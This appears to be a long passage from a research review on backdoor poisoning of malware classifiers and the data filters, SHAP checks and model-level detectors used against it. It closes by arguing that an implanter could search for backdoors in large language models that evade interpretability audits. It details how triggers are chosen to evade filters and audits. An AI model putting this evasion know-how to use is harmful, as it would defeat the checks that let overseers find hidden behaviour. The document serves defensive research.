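| The 2020 blending strategy | 46.9 / 0.1 | 86.9 / 0.0 | 7.2 / 1.2 | 72.3 / 2.6 |
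| Little influence, and found together in benign files | 28.8 / 3.6 | 79.3 / 1.1 | 11.4 / 2.8 | 98.9 / 10.3 |
| High in each feature's usual range | 45.6 / 26.3 | 93.7 / 6.3 | 9.7 / 22.8 | 92.7 / 29.1 |

The researchers set the isolation forest to remove 2% of the files, so deleting files at random would remove about 2% of the poisoned ones. The filter again did no better than that against the 2020 blending strategy.

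With randomly chosen files on EMBER 2018, the trigger that blended in succeeded 46.9% of the time, compared with 77.7% for rare values, which the filter caught every time. On EMBER2024, no method did well with random files. Blending in barely reduced success in one condition, malware-like files from EMBER2024. There, the values that had little influence and occurred together succeeded 98.9% of the time, within a percentage point of rare values, and the filter found only 10.3% of the poison. That is about five times better than chance, but it would leave nearly 1,900 of some 2,080 poisoned files in the training set.

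That result was not typical. In the same condition, the older blending strategy succeeded 27 percentage points less often than rare values. On EMBER 2018, the values that did so well on EMBER2024 succeeded 19 points less often than rare ones. The best-hidden method took its values from representative benign files. The filter found essentially none of its poison in any of the four conditions, but its success rate ranged from 3% to 67%. An attacker who wanted reliability might prefer values high in each feature's usual range, which succeeded about 93% of the time on both datasets when the files resembled malware, though the filter found 29% of that poison on EMBER2024.

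The choice of files matters because a classifier learns a trigger only if a file's other features don't already explain its label. Tian and colleagues argue this with a toy example. If a poisoned file looks like typical harmless software, the classifier can label it benign from its other features. If most of the file resembles malware, the trigger may be the only feature that explains the "benign" label, so the classifier has to give it more weight. This probably also explains how an attacker can avoid some of the drawback of density, since the clean files that share the trigger are mostly ordinary benign software and compete less with poison that resembles malware.

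Against the EMBER neural network, Tian and colleagues found that adding more typical benign files weakened the backdoor, while a single poisoned file could be enough to hide all malware with the trigger. Screening files with a classifier already in use isn't dependable either, though it might flag files chosen for their resemblance to malware. In another test, the researchers used 100 files that a clean model rated more than 99% likely to be benign but that were unusual for benign files by a different measure. The poisoned model caught fewer than 1% of the malware with the trigger.

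Utomo and colleagues checked two other filters, clustering and spectral signatures, with malware-like files. When triggers used rare values or common ones with little influence, clustering found 64% to 77% of the poison and spectral signatures found 59% to 98%. For the two better-hidden methods in the lower half of the table, clustering found 27% to 44% and spectral signatures found 1% to 10%. The methods rank in the same order as with the isolation forest, but clustering would still remove a substantial part of the better-hidden poison.

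The spectral-signature filter performed far better than it did in 2020, even though it removed only 2% of the files rather than 15%. This may be because Utomo and colleagues first put all the features on a common scale, which Severi and colleagues don't mention doing. Without that step, a feature with very large values, such as file size in bytes, can dominate the direction of greatest variation and hide the trigger. If scaling explains the difference, part of the attackers' apparent success in 2020 came from a badly prepared filter.

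The newer figures also have limits. Utomo and colleagues ran each condition three times, and in several of them the standard deviation of the success rate was between 17 and 20 percentage points. They attacked only LightGBM models and altered no real files. The success rates are for a model trained on all of the poison, as is clear from the 100% recall for rare values. The paper doesn't report how often the attacks succeeded after filtering and retraining, or how many clean files each filter removed. Filtering and retraining may not change the success rates of the hidden triggers much, because the isolation forest left most of the poison in place, but clustering could have a larger effect.

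### What a filter has to assume

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no filter can work without assumptions about the data or the attack, although better preparation can improve one. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made a classifier trained on these photographs more likely to label it a cat. Hats appear in ordinary photographs, so nothing in the data itself distinguishes this trigger from a natural pattern. The researchers also found that a tennis ball worked as a trigger in an unpoisoned standard image dataset.

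The spectral-signature filter, for instance, assumes that poisoned examples lie far from clean ones. Tran and colleagues proved that a filter of this kind can separate the two groups if

(distance between the groups' averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is the largest variance that either group may have in any direction. In their image tests, as little as 5% of a class was poisoned, which puts the required distance at about 11σ. The 6,000 poisoned files in the malware study made up about 2% of the benign class, which raises it to about 17σ. These figures are rough, because the condition is sufficient without being necessary and the constant is somewhat arbitrary. But they show that a filter of this kind needs scarcer poison to stand out more, while blending brings it closer to the crowd.

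The image tests were also easier in two other ways. The poisoned pictures carried wrong labels, so an aeroplane labelled "bird" differed from real birds by more than its trigger. And the filter needed a neural network's internal representation, which amplifies the trigger. When Tran and colleagues applied the filter directly to the pixels, the signal was too weak. In a malware classifier, by contrast, clean-label poison is correctly labelled benign software, and an ensemble of trees has no comparable internal representation.

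Other defences assume that common features alone are enough to classify well. A defender can then limit the influence of anything that appears in only a few training examples, and in some cases prove that a small amount of poison will fail. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic for many real datasets, where rare features matter for accuracy. Merging rare values in the malware data also limits the influence of rare features, though less strictly, which may be why it increased false alarms.

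Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the average of a model's output on examples with a given feature when k of its training examples have that feature. A higher output means that the model favours the example's label more clearly. The feature's strength at k is the effect of adding one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

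To estimate the strength of a small red square as a feature, researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned image dataset and compared models whose training data contained different numbers of squares. Their filter approximates this estimate with less compute and removes the examples that contain the strongest feature.

A blended trigger is difficult for this filter because clean files that match the trigger reduce how much the model learns from each additional poisoned file. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, that feature would make a better trigger, and a defence has no reason to flag the weaker one. This is reasonable as a point about definitions, but a security company still has a problem if a weak backdoor lets through 17% of an attacker's malware.

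The malware studies measured blending in as a way to escape data filters. Severi and colleagues and Utomo and colleagues tested whether a defender could pick poisoned files out of a training set, and neither team searched the trained classifier for a backdoor. The poisoned files resemble benign ones, but training on them teaches the model a rule, and for the attack to work, that rule has to outweigh all other signs of malware in a file. A model-level detector can look for that rule even if the data filter missed every poisoned file.

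## Whether such a trigger also hides from explanations

An obvious way to look for a backdoor in a finished classifier is to run SHAP on its decisions and check for features with too much influence. A trigger chosen with SHAP might seem safe from that check, but the malware studies don't establish this. "Evading an audit" can mean four different things:

- An attacker uses an explanation tool to aim the attack, for example by picking a trigger's features with SHAP.
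- Poisoned examples get past a filter on the training data.
- The explanation itself becomes false, so that it no longer reflects what drives the model's output.
- An implanter shapes a hidden behaviour so that a tool examining the finished model misses it.

SHAP might immediately expose a trigger that was aimed using SHAP. Severi and colleagues tested their malware triggers only against data filters, and they report no test of whether SHAP, run on the backdoored classifier, would single out the trigger. Utomo and colleagues calculated their SHAP values on a clean classifier and also tested only data filters. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of SHAP-based detection on explanation-guided malware triggers.

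Falsified explanations are a separate phenomenon. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) built image classifiers in which a trigger changed the prediction on at least 99.6% of images and also made the explanation misleading. Their attacker controlled the training process, whereas a clean-label attacker only contributes files.

### Why SHAP ought to expose a working trigger

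Because SHAP values have to add up to the model's output, a trigger that changes the output must also change the attributions. Suppose a backdoored classifier scores a piece of malware at +4 in log-odds, and adding the trigger lowers the score to −2, which counts as benign. The attributions then fall by 6 in total. The attacker changed only the trigger's features, so most of the fall should be in those features' attributions.

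The attribution each trigger feature gets depends on how many features the trigger has. Suppose a backdoor lowers the score by 6 only when all eight trigger values are present, and the full combination is rare in other files. Whatever order the features are revealed in, the score drops only when the last of the eight appears. Each is equally likely to be last, so each gets −6/8, or −0.75. With sixteen features, each would get −0.375. A longer trigger spreads the same total over more features, so ordinary features may outrank every one of them. A trained classifier probably won't follow such a strict rule, but the attributions must still account for the 6-point drop.

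Explanations can expose the trigger only if someone explains a file that carries it. An analyst who uses explanations to understand alerts won't see such a file, because malware that gets through a backdoor raises no alert. An auditor who checks a new classifier before release is unlikely to have any malware with the trigger. But a security company holds the poisoned benign files, and explanations of those files should also give weight to the trigger.

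### Why the trigger might still look normal

A large attribution is suspicious only if it is unusual. Explanation-guided attacks use features that the classifier already relies on, so an analyst would expect those features to have large attributions. The table gives invented attributions, in log-odds, for two files that a backdoored classifier labels benign. The starting value is zero, so each column adds up to the file's score.

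| Feature | Ordinary benign program | Malware with a four-feature trigger |
|---|---|---|
| File size | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Number of imported functions | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| Number of readable strings | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| Size of the code section | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| All other features together | +0.4 | +3.1 |
| Score | −4.0 | −2.9 |

The same four features lead both lists, in the same order, and all of them push towards "benign". The malware's values are somewhat larger, but values also vary among harmless programs. The best clue is in the row for all other features, which together push the malware's score 3.1 points towards "malicious". That averages less than 0.002 for each of the more than 2,300 features, so a chart of the most important features wouldn't show it. An auditor could look for programs whose top features push one way while the rest push the other, but harmless programs that resemble malware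 would also show this pattern.

Blended triggers are the hardest to detect from explanations, because their values already pushed many files towards "benign" before any poisoning. The weak-evidence strategy also picks important features, but it gives them values that had little influence on the clean classifier. The poisoned classifier has to treat those values, at least in combination, as strong evidence that a file is harmless. A company that kept its previous classifier could explain the same files with both versions and look for values that had gained influence. Weak-evidence triggers seem more likely than blended ones to be caught this way, but ordinary retraining changes attributions too, so only an experiment could settle whether they would stand out.

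The data-filter results can't replace that experiment, because a trigger that looks normal in an attribution list may look odd in the data. One of the eight methods that Utomo and colleagues compared picks each value separately, by how strongly it pushes the model towards "benign". Such values might not look strange in an attribution list, yet the isolation forest found about 99% of the poison in all four test conditions. Each value was plausible on its own, but the method didn't check whether the values occur together in real files.

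### Whether SHAP gives credit to the right features

The argument that SHAP would expose the trigger also assumes that SHAP credits the features a model uses. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) shows that it may not when features overlap, as many features of a Windows file do. The paper mainly criticizes conditional SHAP, which fills in unknown values from files that share the known ones. If m features carry exactly the same information and the model uses only one, conditional SHAP gives each 1/m of the credit.

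They tested this on EMBER 2018 by adding an exact copy of each of 20 features. In a LightGBM model, the total attribution of the original features fell by about half, from 4.08 to 2.06, and the copies received 2.26. The model's accuracy did not change. A decision tree can split on a copy as easily as on the original, so some of the copies' attribution may reflect the model actually using them. Results for XGBoost, another tree-based model, were erratic. As the researchers added up to 100 copies, some groups of features lost more than 80% of their attribution while others gained.

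Conditional SHAP can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose that a model has two features, B and R, and uses only B. For a file in which R has the value r, Mohseni and colleagues prove that R gets

φ_R = ½ × (average output for files with R = r − average output for all files)

If the model's average score is 0.5 and files with R = r average 0.7, R gets an attribution of +0.10. If files with R = r average only 0.4 in the next month's data and the overall average stays the same, R's attribution flips to −0.05, although neither the model nor the file has changed. Auditors who compared attributions from month to month could therefore find changes unrelated to poisoning, unless they used the same reference files both times.

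Mohseni and colleagues didn't test backdoors, so their results don't show that SHAP would miss one. Overlap between features shifts credit among them but doesn't change the total. But many Windows features overlap, so part of a trigger's credit could end up on features the attacker didn't change.

The closest thing to a SHAP-based detector for such triggers comes from network security. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) calculated SHAP values for undisguised malicious traffic and trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct them. The system flags traffic whose SHAP values the neural network reconstructs badly. It is meant to catch traffic altered to fool an untampered model. A version for backdoors would instead have to learn what attributions normally look like for files that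 the classifier calls benign. A blended trigger would be a hard test for it, since SHAP would attribute the trigger's effect to features that often push benign files in the same direction.

### Backdoor detectors that use attributions

Attributions have exposed backdoors in image classifiers. In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020) built a detector that checks a whole model for a backdoor. It needs the trained network and a few clean images, but no poisoned ones. For each image, it takes a class the network did not choose and calculates how strongly each neuron in the second-to-last layer pushed towards that class. In a backdoored network, the neurons that respond to the trigger also respond to ordinary parts of images, so they push towards the attacker's target class even when the trigger is absent.

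The detector then raises the activity of the highest-ranked neurons, a few at a time, and records how quickly the network's accuracy falls. Accuracy tends to drop sharply if a few neurons carry a backdoor, and more gradually if the network is clean. The detector repeats this for every class, and a second neural network classifies the resulting curves. Training this second network requires hundreds of models already known to be clean or backdoored.

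Sikka and colleagues report the detector's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.95 on 810 classifiers of handwritten digits and 0.89 on 1,000 traffic-sign classifiers from a US government benchmark. On two later rounds of the benchmark, which had more varied models and triggers, it scored 0.75 and 0.72.

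Nobody had designed the backdoors in these tests to beat this detector, but the results suggest how an attacker could. On models from the second round, one version of the detector scored 0.95 when the trigger worked on images of every class, but only 0.55 when it worked on a single class. It also scored lower on triggers that were colour filters over the whole image (0.65) than on small patches (0.83). An attacker who needed to disguise only one kind of object could probably have avoided detection without elaborate countermeasures.

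The method may also fit malware poorly. Sikka and colleagues argue that a backdoor becomes concentrated in a few neurons when training makes the trigger robust to small changes, which an attacker needs if the trigger must work through a camera. A malware author can set the trigger's values exactly, so the trigger doesn't need that robustness. LightGBM also has no neurons to examine.

Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, used attributions to search the training set for poisoned images. For each image, they made a heatmap of how much each pixel contributed to a trained network's decision, then sorted the heatmaps of one class into two groups. If the network recognises most "80 km/h" signs by their digits but some by a small sticker, the two groups should separate clean images from poisoned ones. Their comparison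 ignores position, so two stickers count as similar even if they are in different corners.

The method did well against clean-label poisoning when enough images were poisoned. When 5% of the images in the class were poisoned, it found 96% of them and flagged no clean images. At 2%, it flagged every poisoned image but also 46% of the clean ones, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. When the poisoned images had wrong labels, it found 91% of them at 5% and none at 2%.

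The attackers in these tests had not planned for heatmap clustering either, though some made their stickers fainter to hide them from human viewers. With a third of the class poisoned, a fainter sticker cut the share of poison found to 74%, and the faintest cut it to 58%. As with blending in malware data, hiding the trigger also weakened the backdoor, with the attack's success rate falling to 78% and then 26%.

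Heatmap clustering requires the defender to know which class to search, which would be easy for a malware classifier because clean-label poison is always among the benign files. The amount of poison is a bigger problem, because the 6,000 poisoned files in the 2020 malware study were about 2% of the benign class, the level at which the method broke down on traffic signs. Malware features might separate better or worse than images of road signs, but the traffic-sign results give little reason to expect the method to work.

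Defenders can also use the attacker's reliance on important features. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) reason that a trigger made of unimportant features rarely works, so a defender can limit the search to important ones. Their data filter groups the benign training examples by selected features and isolates suspicious groups step by step. It cut the success of earlier malware and network-traffic attacks by up to 90%, even with up to 5% of the data poisoned. Those attacks predate the filter, so the attackers could not have planned for it. The filter also doesn't explain the finished model's decisions.

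### Explanations that a model writes itself

A language model can classify a text and also generate an explanation for the label. An auditor can check these explanations in addition to feature attributions, though they may not describe what actually produced the label. *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) includes a preliminary detector based on such explanations. Given five examples, GPT-4o distinguished explanations for clean inputs from explanations for poisoned ones with 97.5% accuracy. However, a defender who doesn't yet know of a backdoor would have no poisoned examples to give it.

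Liu and Zou (2026) dropped that requirement in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*. They put backdoors into two language models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters. The models' tasks included judging film reviews, spotting toxic comments and sorting news by topic. When the trigger was present, the models gave the attacker's chosen label at least 98.7% of the time.

The defence asks the model for a label and a short summary of its reasons, and measures how far the summary departs from the text:

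drift = 1 − the larger of (share of the summary's content words found in the text) and (similarity between the summary and the closest clause in the text)

If a summary has ten content words and seven of them appear in the text, the drift is at most 0.3. A trigger often changes the label without giving the model a matching reason to quote, so the drift rises. The defender uses 256 clean examples to set a cut-off that should flag about 5% of clean inputs, and doesn't need to know the trigger or have access to the model's internals.

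The defence worked very well against attackers who did not know of it. Liu and Zou tested 40 combinations of model, task and attack, and fewer than 2% of attacks got through in 37 of them. The three exceptions all involved Qwen2.5 on the news task, where 6%, 10% and 50% of attacks got through. The defence never flagged more than 3.7% of clean inputs. A rival method, which checks whether the model's stated reasoning supports its label, let through at least 42% of attacks in every combination. The useful signal seems to come from comparing the explanation with the text rather than from asking for an explanation.

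Liu and Zou also tested attackers who knew of the defence and taught the model to give well-grounded explanations along with the false labels. They tested this only on Qwen2.5 with the news task, which was already the hardest case. Between 69% and 92% of these attacks got through, even with a cut-off meant to flag more clean inputs (10%). When the attackers didn't know of the defence, between 1% and 50% got through on the same task, with a cut-off meant to flag fewer clean inputs.

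A check that takes more computation recovered part of the loss. It tests whether the model gives the same label when it sees only the passages it quoted, the text without them, or separate parts of the text. At the 10% level, 46% to 63% of the attacks still got through, which Liu and Zou consider too many for an automatic filter. The check relies on the backdoored model to judge its own evidence, and a model can quote the sentence the attacker inserted.

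This failure doesn't carry over directly to SHAP. A written explanation is part of the model's output, so an attacker who supplies training examples can shape it directly. SHAP values are calculated from many outputs, and a clean-label attacker can influence them only through the choice of trigger and poisoned files. Such an attacker might find SHAP harder to evade than a check on written explanations.

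## Detectors the attackers had not planned for

In 2020, an isolation forest did no better than chance at finding the files that carried the blended malware trigger. This result applies to only one filter with one set-up. No experiment can show that the backdoor is hidden, because that would mean it evades every tool a defender might use, including those not yet invented. Claims about defences are limited in the same way, because a filter that stops every published attack may fail against the next one.

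Researchers have since tried the blended trigger against tools that its designers had not tested, and it did much worse against some of them.

### A detector trained on other backdoored models

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced MNTD, a model-level detector that doesn't need the suspect model's training data. The defender first trains thousands of small stand-in models for the same task. Half are clean, and each of the others has a randomly chosen backdoor. The defender then gives every stand-in the same few input queries and trains a second classifier to tell from the outputs which stand-ins have a backdoor. During this training, the defender adjusts the queries to make the two groups' outputs differ as much as possible. Finally, the defender gives the suspect model the adjusted queries, and the second classifier scores its outputs.

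The queries don't have to contain the suspect model's trigger, because MNTD looks for traces that a backdoor leaves in the model's responses to other inputs. With ten queries, and stand-ins trained on 2% as much data as the suspect models, it reached an average AUC of 0.97 on image, speech, text and tabular data, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It also worked on backdoors unlike those in the stand-ins. The stand-ins' image triggers covered at most 5 by 5 pixels, and the AUC was between 0.89 and 0.999 for much larger shapes.

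*Jigsaw Puzzle* reports a test of MNTD on the blended trigger, which it treats as the stealthiest version of the 2020 attack. The researchers trained 4,608 stand-in models, then checked 128 clean and 128 backdoored malware classifiers. The AUC averaged 0.919 over five runs with adjusted queries and 0.800 without the adjustment. MNTD could therefore detect the backdoor fairly easily in the finished model, even though an isolation forest had not distinguished the poisoned files from ordinary ones.

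An AUC doesn't measure how many false alarms come with each detection. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed bell curves with the same spread, a defender using a detector with an AUC of 0.919 could catch about 84% of backdoored models while flagging 16% of clean ones. If ten of 1,000 models were backdoored, the defender would get about 8 detections and 158 false alarms. A flag would therefore justify investigating a model further, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

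The test also somewhat favored the detector. The attackers poisoned 4% of the training data, four times as much as in the 2020 filter tests, and a weaker backdoor might be harder to detect. The defender also knew which 35 features an attacker could edit and used only those for the stand-ins' triggers. *Jigsaw Puzzle* calls this common knowledge. That assumption seems fair for Windows files, but it may matter a great deal elsewhere. When Tian and colleagues ran MNTD on backdoors with triggers made of sparse values, it scored 0.84 on Windows classifiers and 0.53, barely better than guessing, on Android ones. They attribute the difference to the number of features the attacker could edit, which was 35 for Windows and more than 900 for Android.

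The *Jigsaw Puzzle* researchers went on to design a backdoor for Android classifiers that MNTD missed, with an AUC of at most 0.56.

Xu and colleagues had already found that an attacker who controlled the model's training and knew every detail of MNTD always evaded it, with almost no loss of accuracy or attack success. Xu's team responded by giving the second classifier random parameters, which the defender can redraw for each check, and adjusting only the queries. An attacker who knew this procedure but not the random numbers was much less successful. The detector's AUC averaged 0.89 over nine tests, compared with 0.96 when nobody was trying to evade it. This attacker had as much control as an implanter who trains the model, and far more than someone who only uploads files to a threat feed.

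### A filter based on the attacker's reasoning

The 2024 data filter by Severi and colleagues, which searches the important features that the attack relies on, works in five steps:

1. The defender fits a decision tree to the data and keeps the features that it ranks as most important, which for Windows files means 16 out of 2,351.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the benign training files by those features. Files with the same trigger have similar values there, so they should end up together.
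3. The defender assumes that the largest group is clean and trains a model on it, along with all the malware. The malware needs no checking, because a clean-label attacker poisons only benign files.
4. The defender measures how badly this model does on each remaining group, adds the groups with the lowest error to the training set and retrains. Each round adds another 5% of the groups.
5. The defender either deletes the groups that look suspicious or "patches" them, overwriting their most important features with values from files already judged clean.

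The measure of error in the fourth step is the model's average loss. For a benign file it is

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gives to "benign". A file with p = 0.95 has a loss of 0.05, while one with p = 0.10 has a loss of 2.30.

The simplest rule for the last step is to stop after admitting 80% of the groups and treat the rest as suspicious. This suits conspicuous triggers, which a clean model often mistakes for signs of malware. A blended trigger already looks benign to a clean model, so its loss should start low, and more of the blended poison did get in before the cut-off. The other rule looks at how much each group's loss changes once the model has trained on it:

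Δ = loss after − loss before

The detector flags groups of files whose loss falls about two standard deviations more than usual. A steep fall suggests the group taught the model something the other files had not.

The table shows the attacks' percentage success rates against LightGBM when the defender used this second rule. The conspicuous triggers are the two kinds from the 2020 study that used rare values or common values with little influence.

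| Trigger | Training data poisoned | No defence | Suspicious groups deleted | Suspicious groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 0.5% | 24.5 | 5.6 | 19.5 |
| Conspicuous | 1% | 34.3 | 6.5 | 36.1 |
| Conspicuous | 2% | 59.4 | 6.4 | 47.2 |
| Conspicuous | 4% | 98.7 | 7.0 | not reported |
| Blended | 0.5% | 3.9 | 1.4 | 19.9 |
| Blended | 1% | 9.1 | 1.8 | 36.0 |
| Blended | 2% | 19.2 | 1.5 | 36.4 |
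| Blended | 4% | 49.0 | 1.5 | not reported |

Deleting the suspicious groups nearly eliminated the blended backdoor. The result at 4% poisoning is the most convincing, because at 1% the attack rarely succeeded even without a defence. A fall from 49.0% to 1.5% is too large for chance alone to explain, even though these figures come from a random tenth of the EMBER training data and only two runs per condition.

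The filtered classifiers wrongly flagged between 2.0% and 2.4% of benign files. At 2%, scanning a million benign files would raise 20,000 false alarms, and Severi and colleagues describe false positives as particularly expensive for security vendors. Deleting whole groups also removes clean files, including unusual ones that the classifier needs for training. Patching keeps those files in the training set, and it lowered the false-positive rate to between 1.6% and 1.8%.

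But patching was a poor defence. Against the blended trigger at 1% poisoning, it raised the attack's success rate from 9% to 36%. The paper doesn't explain the rise. Patching may leave part of the trigger in place while scrambling the features that would otherwise explain why the file is benign, so that the model relies more on what remains of the trigger.

The filter's results on network traffic were less encouraging. There, the 80% cut-off worked better against conspicuous triggers, cutting the success rate to 6.5% or less, while deleting groups by their change in loss left it between 30% and 53% in all but the lightest attack. A defender who doesn't know what the attack looks like would struggle to choose between the two rules. The network researchers had also built triggers to resemble ordinary traffic. These succeeded 30% to 62% of the time without a defence, and still 36% to 46% of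 the time after deletion by change in loss. So the good result for the blended malware trigger doesn't extend to blended triggers in general.

Severi and colleagues concede that an attacker who knew about the filter could adapt to it. If the trigger used some unimportant features, the poisoned files would be less likely to form a group, but the attack would probably succeed less often. The size of that drop is unknown. The tests also did not include the 2023 attack by Tian and colleagues, who chose features for their sparse values rather than their importance.

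### Eight defences against sparse triggers

Tian and colleagues tested their attack against eight defences, including MNTD, the isolation forest and a filter that clusters files by the network's internal activity. The attack was about as strong on Android with 100 poisoned apps as on Windows with 30 poisoned files. Five of the eight defences did almost nothing. Apart from MNTD, only two had much effect, and neither was satisfactory.

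One defense was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs each file's features to try to smooth out a trigger's odd values. It raised the share of triggered malware caught to 45% on Android, but only to 2% on Windows. The other was DP-SGD, a training method that limits how much any single example can change the model and adds noise. With it, the Windows classifier caught at least 96% of the triggered malware, but its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 86%, far too low for a real product.

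The researchers suspect that most of these defences failed because they were designed for images, where every pixel has the same fixed range of values. Malware features can have enormous ranges with long gaps between values. The researchers compressed these ranges by merging rare values. This had already weakened the attack, and it also made some of the failed defences work.

With 2,000 poisoned files in the compressed Windows data, adding the autoencoder raised the share of triggered malware caught from 41% to at least 90%, with 97.7% accuracy on ordinary files. Neural Cleanse, another defence, searches for a small pattern that makes a model misclassify nearly everything. It recovered none of the trigger's 16 features before compression and six afterwards, along with three wrong ones. Retraining the classifier with that partial trigger raised the share of triggered malware caught to 97%.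 The isolation forest now found 1,862 of the 2,000 poisoned files but also discarded more than 200,000 benign ones.

The attackers planned for compression but don't seem to have planned for its combination with an autoencoder or Neural Cleanse, so the catch rates of 90% and 97% are less reliable than the 41% for compression alone.

### Repairing a model without finding the trigger

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without first confirming that one exists. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for repairing neural networks that malware analysts have bought or downloaded. It needs some clean data but no knowledge of the attack. The defender trains a fresh network on the clean data while making its internal activity match statistics stored in the suspect network. The parts that change most are the most likely to carry the backdoor. The defender then adds noise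 to the suspect network and retrains it, repeatedly pushing those parts in the opposite direction from normal training.

On a neural network trained on EMBER, the method cut the blended trigger's success rate from about 99% to 15–18%. Five other ways of retraining on clean data left it at 99% or higher. The method also worked on the *Jigsaw Puzzle* backdoor, lowering its success rate from 83–99.9% to 1–13%. But Nguyen and colleagues poisoned at least 0.5% of the training data, while the backdoors that MNTD missed used 0.1% to 0.2%, so their result may not hold at these lower rates.

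The repair lowered accuracy on ordinary Windows files from 99.0% to 96.5%, so the classifier made about three and a half times as many mistakes. In the main tests, the defender also had clean data equal to 10% of the training set. Severi and colleagues argue that such data is expensive in security work because experts have to verify it. When they tried a different repair method on a network-traffic classifier, clean data equal to 1% of the training set was not enough to stop the attack, and 5% only reduced its success rate from about 65% to 30%. Neither method, as tested, applies to tree-based models such as LightGBM.

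In most of these contests, the side that designed its method later won, partly because researchers who already have the other side's finished method can keep adjusting their own until it wins. The *Jigsaw Puzzle* backdoor beat a detector from 2019 and lost to a repair method from 2024, and the clustering filter beat attacks that its designers had helped to create. MNTD's result on the blended trigger is an exception, since the detector came first. That makes it better evidence of a general ability to find backdoors than the lower attack success rates under the clustering filter, even though those look more impressive.

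### Triggers that other people can find

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) argue in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* that other people can also exploit a backdoor, even though the attacker who planted it presumably wants exclusive use. They looked for substitute triggers in image classifiers using the finished model and some test images, but not the original trigger or the training data. They altered images to fool a smoothed version of the classifier, and a person then picked out patches that looked suspicious.

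The substitute triggers worked better than the originals in all six main tests. Against a five-class model with a conventional backdoor, the best substitute succeeded 89% of the time and the original 73%. Against a similar model with a clean-label backdoor, the figures were 68% and 59%. Randomly cropped patches succeeded no more than about 20% of the time in any test. The researchers also tried a black-and-white trigger meant to blend in with pictures of pandas. It left no obvious coloured patches to pick out, but they still found a substitute that succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 76% for the original.

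The same inspection helped people recognise poisoned models. Fifteen participants with basic knowledge of machine learning saw ten labelled examples, then each judged 50 classifiers from a public benchmark. Those who used the smoothed images were right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw altered images made without smoothing. A third group used heatmaps of feature attributions and was right only 52% of the time, but the heatmaps were for clean images without the trigger. Each group had only five people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, though the gap between 89% and 52% is large.

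Sun and colleagues conclude that no backdoor in a poisoned classifier is secret, but their evidence supports this only for image models with patch triggers. They left out triggers such as colour filters and image warping, and they acknowledge that their expertise may have helped them find good patches.

Malware would be harder to inspect in this way, because nobody can spot a suspicious patch in a list of 2,351 numbers. An automatic search might still find substitute triggers. When Tian and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their poisoned Windows classifier before compression, it produced a 37-feature pattern that shared nothing with the real trigger. The search was set to find a pattern that fools the classifier on 99% of samples, so this could be a substitute trigger created by the poisoning or an ordinary weakness that a clean classifier would share. Sun and colleagues checked for such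 weaknesses by trying their patches on clean image classifiers, and the patches rarely fooled them. The same check on a clean malware classifier would show whether the 37 features were related to the backdoor.

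## The argument from malware classifiers to large models

None of the malware studies tested an interpretability tool on a large model. Anyone who reads them as a warning about audits of large models needs an argument to get from one to the other. A fair version has four premises:

1. The implanter can get the auditor's tool or a good substitute.
2. The implanter can produce the same hidden behaviour in many ways.
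3. The tool's verdict differs between those ways.
4. The implanter can afford to search among them.

If implants vary and the audit tool misses some of them, then some implant works and passes the audit. An implanter with access to the tool could find it if the search took little compute.

The difficulty of the search depends on p, the share of working implants that would pass. An implanter who tries N of them at random finds at least one that passes with probability

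1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is the chance that a single try produces an implant that evades the audit, 300 independent tries give a 95% chance of at least one success when p is 1%, but only a 0.03% chance when p is one in a million. The malware studies don't estimate p for a large model, but they show that an attacker can do better than random search. The 2020 blending strategy chose trigger values from dense parts of the data, without trial runs against a filter, and the resulting trigger evaded the isolation forest.

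### Getting the auditor's tool

The malware attackers could easily get SHAP because it is public, and a surrogate model worked about as well as the real classifier when they could edit only 17 features. But they used SHAP to design the trigger, and nobody then used it to audit the classifier. The surrogate results show that an attacker can manage without the victim's model, but they don't show that an attacker would have the auditor's tool.

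Many tools for large models are public too. Anyone can train a probe or a sparse autoencoder on a model whose weights are available. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released the code for the J++ lens, along with ready-made lenses and an online demonstration. The lens reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. At each layer it applies a single linear map, which the researchers estimate from how the model responds to small changes in its activity there.

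*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents another public tool, which puts a model's internal activity into words. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe a snapshot of the model's activity in text, and the other learns to rebuild the snapshot from the text alone. The researchers released the training code and trained versions for popular open models. Anthropic also announced, in *Natural language autoencoders*, an interactive front end for trying the tool on several of these models. AI News reported that Microsoft researchers have published a method for scanning open-weight models for backdoors without knowing the trigger or its effect.

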